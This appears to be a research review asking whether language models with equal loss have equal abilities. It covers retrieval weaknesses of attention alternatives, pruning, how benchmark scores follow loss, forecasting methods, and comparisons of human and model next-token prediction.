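Attention gives a Transformer access to every earlier token. The computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have designed alternatives that need less. Many of these compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Models that use them now have losses close to those of Transformers, but are much worse at retrieving exact details.

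Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, pretrained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters to find out where the remaining gap in loss came from. They picked out tokens that complete a repeated phrase, such as a surname that follows a first name for the second time in an article. To exclude stock phrases, they counted only pairs of tokens that had appeared at most 1,250 times in training. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table shows three models with about 360 million parameters, two of which, RWKV and Hyena, use alternatives to attention:

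| Model | Loss on all tokens (nats) | Loss on repeated phrases | Loss on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |

RWKV's overall loss is only 0.03 nats higher than the attention model's, but its loss on repeated phrases is 0.65 nats higher. That adds about 0.042 nats to the average, and RWKV makes up about 0.01 by being slightly better at everything else. Arora and colleagues traced an average of 82% of the gap between attention and its alternatives to repeated phrases. If RWKV improved by another 0.03 nats on ordinary tokens, the two models would have the same average loss, but RWKV would still be far worse at repeating a name. Making the model larger didn't quickly solve the problem, since an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted repeated phrases better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

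*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to equal loss by comparing Pythia with Mamba, which has a fixed-size memory. Models of both kinds had 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and had trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at each size. In one test, the models had to find a phone number in a list of names and numbers. Once the list had at least 70 entries, even the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at copying a long passage of ordinary text.

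A fixed-size memory can't accurately copy text that holds more information than the memory can store, but this limit doesn't explain the results. The researchers calculate that a memory of only 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens, and that the largest Mamba models had enough room for the test passages. These models had apparently not learned to use it. When the researchers trained new models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of letters, Transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best alternative.

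Pythia and Mamba are released models from different developers, so details of training may have contributed to the gap, but the experiments with new models make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The difference also appeared in the more ordinary task of answering questions about a paragraph. The largest Mamba and Pythia models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

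Larger models without attention are also worse than Transformers at retrieving facts from a passage. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. The models without attention matched or beat Transformers on average across 13 standard benchmarks, but all of them did worse than Transformers of the same size when asked for a birth year stated in a 500-token passage. This comparison matches models by benchmark score rather than by loss, so it shows that standard benchmarks can miss the same ability that average loss misses.

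His results also include two Transformers with nearly equal losses. Both had 1.3 billion parameters. The first was an ordinary model trained on two trillion tokens. The second was trained on only one trillion, but had extra "Canon" layers that mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. Their perplexities were 13.30 and 13.17 on Wikipedia articles, and 7.03 and 7.07 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On BabiLong, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, the ordinary model scored 34.1% and the one with Canon layers scored 45.3%. The gap on MMLU was only 1.5 points. Each figure is the better of two runs, which makes small differences unreliable, but not the 11-point gap on BabiLong.

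Developers have responded by mixing a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation, which *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) describes as the main solution. According to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), Qwen3.5 4B has one full-attention layer for every three of the other kind, and a small Granite 4.0 model has one for every nine. Developers who use these hybrids accept some of attention's extra computation to regain an ability that hardly affects average loss.

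### Compressed models

Pruning shrinks a trained model by removing some of its parameters. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) reports that the perplexity of Vicuna models with 7 to 33 billion parameters hardly changed until pruning had removed 45% to 60% of the parameters, by which point their abilities had already changed.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, measured which abilities go first. They pruned models from the OPT and LLaMA families and tested them on facts from memory, on questions about a given passage, and on learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt. On average, the models could lose about 30% of their parameters before their score on TriviaQA, a test of facts, fell by more than a twentieth of its value. On the rule-learning test they could lose 60%. The loss had not stayed equal over this range, as the perplexities show when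 converted to nats:

| Model | Rise in loss with 30% removed | Rise in loss with 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 0.009 | 0.175 |
| OPT-30B | 0.009 | 0.113 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.030 | 0.416 |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.033 | 0.365 |

At 30%, the loss was nearly equal, but factual recall also fell only modestly. A relative drop of 5% would take a model's recall accuracy from 60% to 57%. The results at 60% are more surprising, because the loss rose by much more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, yet the models could still learn a rule from examples almost as well as before. Evidently, a model can keep an ability after a large rise in loss or lose one after a small rise.

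Other reports describe much worse damage to factual recall. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports in its summary of the benchmark from *Compressing LLMs* that removing only 25% to 30% of parameters caused significant losses on knowledge-heavy tasks, while perplexity hardly rose. Models lost over 97% of their accuracy on one test of facts when they were pruned in a fixed pattern, which removes a set number of parameters from every small group. The summary describes perplexity in that case only as "reasonable", which could still mean a sizeable rise.

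Rarely used facts seem to be the most easily lost. *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds that pruned models usually keep broad academic knowledge better than knowledge about particular characters. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning. The two pruning methods that Jin and colleagues used choose which parameters to remove by checking that each layer's output stays about the same on a small sample of text. Most obscure facts don't occur in that sample, so the check doesn't protect the parameters that store them, which may explain the gap.

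Compression results are a different kind of evidence from the training experiments, because pretraining would not normally produce a model with this pattern of damage. They still matter to anyone who uses a compressed model, because unchanged perplexity doesn't guarantee that the model has kept the original's knowledge.

### Which abilities change at equal loss

Models with the same loss differ most often in how well they use information from their context, such as when finding a phone number in a list, repeating a name or following a chain of values. Attention, Canon layers and repeated layers all improve this ability with little or no effect on average loss. Factual recall varies less consistently. It hardly changed when researchers rearranged or repeated layers, but at equal perplexity it was better in models with many experts, and pruning can damage it with little change in loss. Stacking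 and the new optimiser in *Nexus* improved performance on word problems, though the size of these gains is less certain.

A model can lower its loss by storing more facts, by retrieving information from earlier in the text more accurately, or by doing more steps of computation before each prediction. Its design affects which of these is easiest to learn. The experiments in this section mostly compare designs that differ in these respects, so they are likely to show larger differences in ability than comparisons of similar models would. When researchers vary only a model's size and the amount of training, models with equal loss often get nearly equal scores.

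The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. The standard benchmarks in Allen-Zhu's experiments missed a weakness that a single question about a birth year exposed. They could also miss a weakness that all the models shared. He gave the models three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as a named person from the first group, and asked when one of those others was born. No model reliably did better than guessing, which would give 33%. The only partial exception was the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which got about 50% right.

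The largest models in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters. At that size, stacked models still did better on word problems and models with attention still did better on retrieval, so neither difference is confined to very small models. Nobody has published a similar experiment with a frontier model. Training one a second time with only one change would be extremely expensive.

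## How benchmark scores move as loss falls

The strongest evidence that loss tracks ability comes from models that differ only in size and amount of training.

### Small and large models at equal loss

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested six open models from the OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. The models share a tokenizer and a training set, and the tests used copies saved during training. When the researchers plotted average score against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for the six sizes largely overlapped. The curves separated when they plotted score against training computation, and at equal computation the smaller models usually scored higher because they had been trained on more text.

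Models with equal perplexity also made similar predictions for individual tokens. However, the researchers generated passages to which the smallest model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did, and perplexity on those passages followed overall perplexity less closely.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, extended the comparison to harder tests and much longer training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On all 12 tests, models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. The table gives correlations for six of the tests, calculated over the three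 large models together:

| Test | What it covers | Correlation between loss and score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Facts from memory | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday situation continues | −0.994 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | −0.988 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.963 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | −0.903 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.874 |

Loss falls and scores rise during almost any training run, so high correlations between them are easy to get. But a correlation of −0.994 across three model sizes leaves little room for one size to score consistently higher than another at the same loss. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, they typically lie about 1 point from a straight-line fit to loss.

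The correlations for MMLU and GSM8K are lower mainly because scores on those tests don't follow a straight line as loss falls. On these two tests and two similar ones in Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores rose gradually. Xia and colleagues had found a similar pattern on six BIG-bench tasks, where scores rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of 2.08 nats. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because the two sets of models had different tokenizers and training text.

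A threshold of this kind makes forecasting difficult, because someone who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 would have had no reason to expect the later improvement. But it doesn't make every small fall in loss important. A model whose loss falls from 2.21 to 2.19 crosses the threshold but still scores only slightly better than guessing.

### Models from different developers

These models may be so alike because they share a training set. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, therefore compared 31 public base models that differed in developer, training data, tokenizer and design. They measured each model's loss in bits per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They compared the loss on each kind of text with scores on matching benchmarks, such as programming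 tests for code.

The correlation between loss and benchmark scores was about −0.95 in each of the three areas and −0.93 overall. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, and Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, also fitted the pattern in programming. Scores typically differed from the overall straight line by 3.1 points, so two models with equal loss would typically differ by around 4 points. This gap is small compared with the range across all the models, but it is more than half of Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher on MMLU. Some of the scatter is noise, since rewording a prompt can change a score by several points.

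The correlation was much weaker when the text used to measure loss didn't match the subject of the test, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison. These models scored higher than expected from their loss and gave suspiciously high probabilities to problems from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, which suggests that the problems were in their training data. DeepSeek's programming models also scored higher than expected, perhaps for a similar reason, but the researchers couldn't confirm it.

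All the measurements used contexts of at most 1,900 tokens, so they would miss most of the differences in long-range ability between some models with equal loss.

### From computation to loss to accuracy

If scores follow loss, a developer can forecast how well a large model will do before paying to train it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method, which has two steps. The developer first trains a series of small models and fits a curve that predicts loss from computation. A second curve then converts the predicted loss into accuracy, usually with an S-shaped formula:

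accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing and a + b is the highest achievable score. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy rises fastest, and k determines how steep the rise is. Many researchers use the loss on the benchmark's own questions and answers as L. This loss is more closely related to the score than loss on ordinary text, but researchers must forecast it separately for each benchmark.

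Suppose that guessing scores 25% on a test, the highest achievable score is 95%, L₀ is 2.00 nats and k is 8. This is about as steep as the curve for MMLU would have to be if loss explained the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The same fall of 0.05 nats then has very different effects:

| Loss before | Loss after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
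| 2.500 | 2.450 | 26.3% | 26.9% | 0.6 |
| 2.200 | 2.150 | 36.8% | 41.2% | 4.4 |
| 2.025 | 1.975 | 56.5% | 63.5% | 7.0 |
| 1.550 | 1.500 | 93.1% | 93.7% | 0.6 |

A small fall in loss can look important or irrelevant depending on how difficult the test is for the models being compared. The models in the last row have almost nothing left to gain on this test, but a harder test with its midpoint at 1.50 nats would show a large improvement between them. Even on the easier test, the gap to 95% shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.3, so the fall in loss removes about a third of the remaining avoidable errors.

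Errors in the predicted loss also cause larger errors in the predicted accuracy where the curve is steep. If the predicted loss is off by 0.02 nats, the predicted accuracy is off by about 2.8 points at the midpoint, but by only 0.2 points at a loss of 2.50.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* points out that this method assumes average loss is enough to predict a benchmark score and that the relationship between the two is S-shaped. Researchers have challenged both assumptions.

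### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps in performance usually come from how researchers score the answers.

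"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. Under exact matching, a model that gets each digit right with probability p gets a five-digit answer right with probability about p^5. If p rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises from 8% to 59%.

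The researchers tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores seemed to jump between model sizes, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models got some whole answers right. The researchers also rescored BIG-bench answers from Google's LaMDA models using the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

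Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think this fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du and colleagues replied by rescoring MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two measures that aren't all-or-nothing, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. By both measures, the models still did no better than guessing until loss reached the threshold.

The Brier score did improve before then, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't a gain in ability. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 100% on every four-option question. If the right answers are evenly spread over the options, its average Brier score is 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although its answers still don't depend on the questions. On this view, only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability.

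They object on similar grounds to using only the probability of the right answer. As the OPT models trained, both the right and the wrong options became more likely. On the six BIG-bench tasks with sudden gains, the probabilities of right and wrong options separated only late in training. A model can therefore get steadily better at predicting what an answer might look like before it can tell which answer is right.

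Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is convincing for arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Du and colleagues' reply is convincing for exam questions but less so for GSM8K, because they didn't rescore that test and a single mistake in a chain of thought can make the final answer wrong. The shared threshold of 2.2 nats is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the four tests are two kinds of test, each in two languages.

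A score near zero can also hide progress that a different test would reveal. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of help with benchmark problems and fits a curve relating accuracy to the amount of help and model size. The curve reliably forecasts accuracy without hints, even when the small models score close to zero unaided.

### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores depend on how likely the model finds each wrong answer, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if it gives each of the other options 20%, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 60%, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

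Training can lower the loss on the right answer and still make the model's answer worse. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 4%, the loss on it falls by 0.69 nats. If the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises from 1% to 5% at the same time, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the scoring method affects the relationship between training compute and benchmark results, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% did when the score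 was that answer's share of the probability given to all the options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and the other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

These results are compatible with the smooth curves of Du and colleagues because they concern single questions, while Du and colleagues averaged over thousands. Averaging removes much of the noise, but not every effect of the wrong answers. If more training makes models assign more probability to common misconceptions, it will lower scores on many questions at once. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, though they don't know whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

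### Training data and the shape of the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what determines the relationship between a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on benchmark answers. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models, including Transformers and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters that they had trained themselves. The two losses generally followed this formula:

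L_test ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text is the loss on ordinary text, and L_test is the loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. E_text and E_test are the lowest values of these losses a model could reach with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings hardly moved it, and neither did replacing the Transformer with Mamba. The tokenizer usually had a minor effect. The researchers conclude that models with the same training data and similar losses will do about equally well on later tests.

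That seems to conflict with the evidence that Mamba is much worse than a Transformer at finding a phone number in a list. But the tests here were short questions about knowledge and common sense, which require little retrieval from context. The researchers also measured loss on the right answers, not accuracy. One series of Mamba models followed the curve for ARC Challenge closely without ever doing better than guessing.

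Training data matters so much because average loss combines many kinds of text. Suppose that the test text is three-quarters prose and one-quarter code, and that two developers train models on different mixtures:

| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on more code | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| B, trained on more prose | 1.90 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

The averages are equal, but model A is probably better at programming. If both developers had used the same mixture of training data, the losses on prose and code would have fallen together in roughly the same way, and the same average would nearly always have meant the same pair of losses. Xia and colleagues' finding that OPT models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order fits this explanation. The explanation also accounts for why Huang and colleagues, whose models had different training data,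 needed to measure loss on text that matched each ability.

More recent experiments support this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture have similar abilities at equal loss, even when the researchers randomise the architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 14 to 600 million parameters, trained on either repeated or paraphrased text. On every task, all the models fell on a single curve, and those with lower loss always did better.

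### Irregular curves

Even when models share the same curve of score against loss, that curve can be hard to extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that the relationship between loss and ability isn't always predictable, and that lower loss sometimes goes with worse results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to see how common such cases are. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores showed no trend, fluctuated widely, changed direction, rose suddenly, or got worse as models improved.

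This figure probably makes the relationship look less regular than it is. The researchers counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clear S-shaped curve could count as irregular. A task can also seem to have no trend because the models' losses are too similar. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test, showed no trend across one set of models but a clearer one across another set with a wider range of losses.

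Other irregularities are harder to explain away. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer choices. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a case in which machine translation scores got worse while pretraining loss continued to fall.

The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better when the two had equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they had equal loss on code in 100 programming languages. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it probably has to become much better at English before its loss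 on code matches that of a RedPajama model.

### Forecasts that skip the loss

The two-step forecast can fail even when loss and accuracy are closely related. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Within their fixed mixture of training data, loss predicted accuracy well, and an S-shaped curve explained over 95% of the variation. But they got better forecasts by predicting accuracy directly from computation:

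−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark.

They fitted both methods to smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average relative error was 2.0% for the direct formula and 6.4% for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss into accuracy. In a separate set of results for twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, but its error was 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test.

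If reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^β, the formula implies that −ln Q is proportional to reducible loss raised to the power α/β. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 50% and developers halve its reducible loss. Accuracy rises to 71% if α and β are equal, and to 84% if α is twice β. Whether a fall in loss brings a disproportionate gain therefore depends on the benchmark.

The forecasts also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, scores on general-knowledge tests still followed the formula, but the models did no better than chance on programming and mathematics. A developer who changes the data mixture for the large run can't rely on a curve fitted to the small ones.

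Researchers can also bypass loss by forecasting what a model could achieve after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the best scores that developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining computation. Its calibration error on data unlike the data used for the fit was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a method that ignored computation, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

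Forecasters can predict benchmark scores from many separate loss measurements instead of a single average. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts benchmark accuracy for different mixtures of training data, and accurate predictions required measuring loss on more than 200 collections of text.

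## Humans predict text worse than models less able than they are

Loss ranks models well when they have learned from the same text. People learn language very differently, so comparing them with models is a harder test of whether loss measures ability in general. Branwen assumed that people predicted text better than the models of 2020 did, and took the gap as a sign of what the models didn't understand. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people directly with the language models of the time in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* and found that the models predicted text better.

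### Guessing the next token

For their first experiment, the researchers built a website that showed players random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Players guessed the most likely next token, saw the right one, and then guessed again. The 60 players were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab, Redwood Research, or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, did better than every player. The researchers excluded tokens that players couldn't enter, such as line breaks.

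An earlier write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gives GPT-3's score as 49% and reports that one player, who had made only 70 guesses, beat the smallest model. The gap between humans and GPT-3 is large with either GPT-3 score. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which the combined guesses of 50 people about a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

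### Estimating human perplexity

Measuring a player's loss requires the probability they gave to the right token, not just the top guess used to measure accuracy. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment used simpler questions to infer them. Its 54 participants read up to 120 tokens from the start of a web page, then saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They rated how likely the first candidate was to be right by choosing one of 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%.

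Each answer implies a ratio r(x, y), which is how many times as likely as y the participant finds x. If y is the right token, its probability follows from the ratios for all tokens x in the vocabulary:

probability of y = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

Suppose the only possible tokens are "tea", "coffee" and "water", and "tea" is correct. A participant who judges "coffee" half as likely as "tea", and "water" a tenth as likely, gives ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. These add up to 1.6, so the participant's probability for "tea" is 1/1.6, or 62.5%, and the loss is 0.47 nats.

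With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions per token. The researchers instead drew about ten alternatives for each prompt from GPT-2 small and divided each ratio by GPT-2's probability for that alternative. The average of the results estimates the full sum. They also had to assume that all participants shared the same probabilities, because they combined answers from different people.

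One candidate token always came from GPT-2, so participants might have judged which one looked machine-written instead of which was more likely. The researchers weighted the points by GPT-2's probabilities so that, in theory, honest answers about the text scored best. Some participants found this scoring hard to understand.

People's estimated perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's and, in the earlier write-up, higher even than a two-layer toy model's. But the estimate covers only 120 tokens and has errors in both directions. Ten samples usually miss the rare alternatives that people find much more likely than GPT-2 does, which makes human loss look too low. When the researchers tried the method on small models whose loss they knew, it underestimated that loss by up to 0.5 bits (0.35 nats), even with about 40 samples.

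Limiting participants to 11 possible answers could make human loss look too high. Suppose a participant is certain of the right token and answers 99% against every alternative. Each alternative counts as 1/99 as likely as the right token. Over 50,000 tokens, these ratios add up to about 505, so the formula gives the right token a probability of 0.2%. The real penalty was probably much smaller, because GPT-2 rarely generated the thousands of implausible tokens that make up most of this sum. The researchers also rounded the models' answers to the same 11 options for comparison. Rounding more coarsely raised the models' perplexity considerably but hardly changed people's, perhaps because people's answers had little fine detail to lose.

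Other methods avoid asking people for probabilities. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter and counted the guesses they needed. His estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 per token. On the Pile, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of 29 and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had 12. Both fall within Shannon's range, so his estimate can't show whether people predict text better or worse than these models, even ignoring the difference in texts. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) repeats his experiment in Ukrainian and states that modern Transformers predict text significantly better than people do.

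### Is low loss necessary for capability?

People had a higher loss than the small models of 2022 but were more capable, so a low loss isn't necessary for capability.

People were almost certainly more capable than the models. GPT-2 was worse than people at writing coherent text, and Shlegeris and colleagues note that some people still outperformed the models of 2022 on mathematics problems. The claim that people had a higher loss needs more scrutiny, because the comparison put people at several disadvantages.

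One reason is lack of training. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and got only 26% to 32% right. The GPT-Neo models had trained on about 247 billion tokens, so five hours is almost no practice by comparison. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people could beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best players would probably lose to much larger models.

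Tokens are also an unnatural unit for people. A player may know the next word but not how the tokenizer splits it. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the text, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. That drop may overstate the effect of tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. In the perplexity experiment, leaving out tokens that weren't words didn't change the conclusion. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* finds that surprisal matches reading behaviour better when summed over all of a word's tokens than when taken from the first token alone.

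People are also bad at stating probabilities, and overconfidence raises their loss just as it raises a model's. This can't explain the result of the first experiment, though, because the players didn't state any probabilities.

These objections leave open how well a trained person could predict text, but they don't show that capability requires low loss, because the players could already write and reason without that training. Some of the gap probably exists because people have the necessary knowledge but can't express it as probabilities for tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests another explanation, that models store more general knowledge than people. It also points out that a model could predict tokens better than people and still be poor at planning.

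Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between writing and predicting. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign a probability to every reasonable one. A model can lower its loss by learning whether a particular website uses "per cent" or "percent", but a writer can use either.

Loss therefore misranks people against small models, but that doesn't make it unreliable for ranking models trained alike. On the Pile, GPT-Neo-125M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-J had perplexities of 29, 18 and 12 and accuracies of 48%, 55% and 58%, so both measures ranked them the same way. Models trained on different text can differ in ability at equal loss, and people also differ from models in their experience, their memory and what they practise. Human loss is a poor target for AI because small models passed it, at least as measured here, without becoming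 as capable as people. For the same reason, Branwen's comparison with human loss can't show how much understanding a model lacks.

### What reading times add

Reading experiments can compare human and model predictions without asking people for probabilities. People tend to read predictable words faster, so the surprisal a model assigns to each word can help explain how long readers spend on it. If better models predicted text more like people do, their surprisal should match reading times more closely.

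Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories, pressing a key to reveal each word. The other came from tracking the eyes of ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple features such as word length, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added each model's surprisal, which is higher for words the model gave a lower probability. In each family, the improvement was largest for the smallest model and shrank with every increase in size.

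The mismatch was especially large for names. Given "Elvis", a large model easily predicts "Presley", but people tend to slow down when they read names. For names, other nouns and adjectives, the largest models' surprisal was typically over 2 bits (1.4 nats) lower than the smallest models', a larger gap than the difference in their average loss.

For function words such as "may" and "and", the predicted reading times were instead too long. Larger models' surprisal is lower overall, so the statistical fit multiplies it by a larger number to match human reading times. But their surprisal at function words had fallen relatively little, so the larger multiplier overcorrected it.

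Later work suggests that the mismatch involves rare words in general. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) compares four families of models with four sets of reading times and finds the strongest mismatch on the least common words. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) finds that most models matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. With further training, they predicted text better but matched reading times less well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that the effect persists when the training data excludes the test text, so memorised test passages don't explain it.

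*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the divergence to models' stronger long-term and short-term memory. A typical English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, so a model is more likely than a reader to predict that Elvis Presley's birthplace is Tupelo. Models also retain the preceding text almost perfectly. When a passage repeats, a Transformer can give its words a probability close to 1, while people predict them much less accurately. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts, which don't control for what readers knew or had to remember.

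Reading times depend on more than prediction, so they can't be converted into a human loss. People may slow down even at a name they expected, because it brings many things to mind. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) finds that predictions taken from a model's inner layers usually match human reading better than its final output does. A large model may therefore form something close to human expectations in its inner layers and improve on them before its final output. Even so, the experiments suggest that knowledge and memory account for much of the models' advantage over people. These are real abilities, but a person can compensate for lacking them by looking up a fact or turning back a page.

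### Finishing other people's sentences

Larger models do become more human-like in how they rank possible next words. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared the predictions of Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with people's answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had completed each sentence with a word. Larger models generally ranked people's answers more accurately, but even the best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.49 with those answers. It gave a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people had chosen.

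A crowd's guesses at the next word can't easily supply the missing figure for human loss. If nobody guesses the word that came next, the crowd gives it a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite. Oh and Linzen estimate that it would take many millions of participants to reliably measure the difference in probability between two unlikely words. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, identify this low resolution as one reason model probabilities explain reading times better than people's completions do.

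### When predicting is harder than writing

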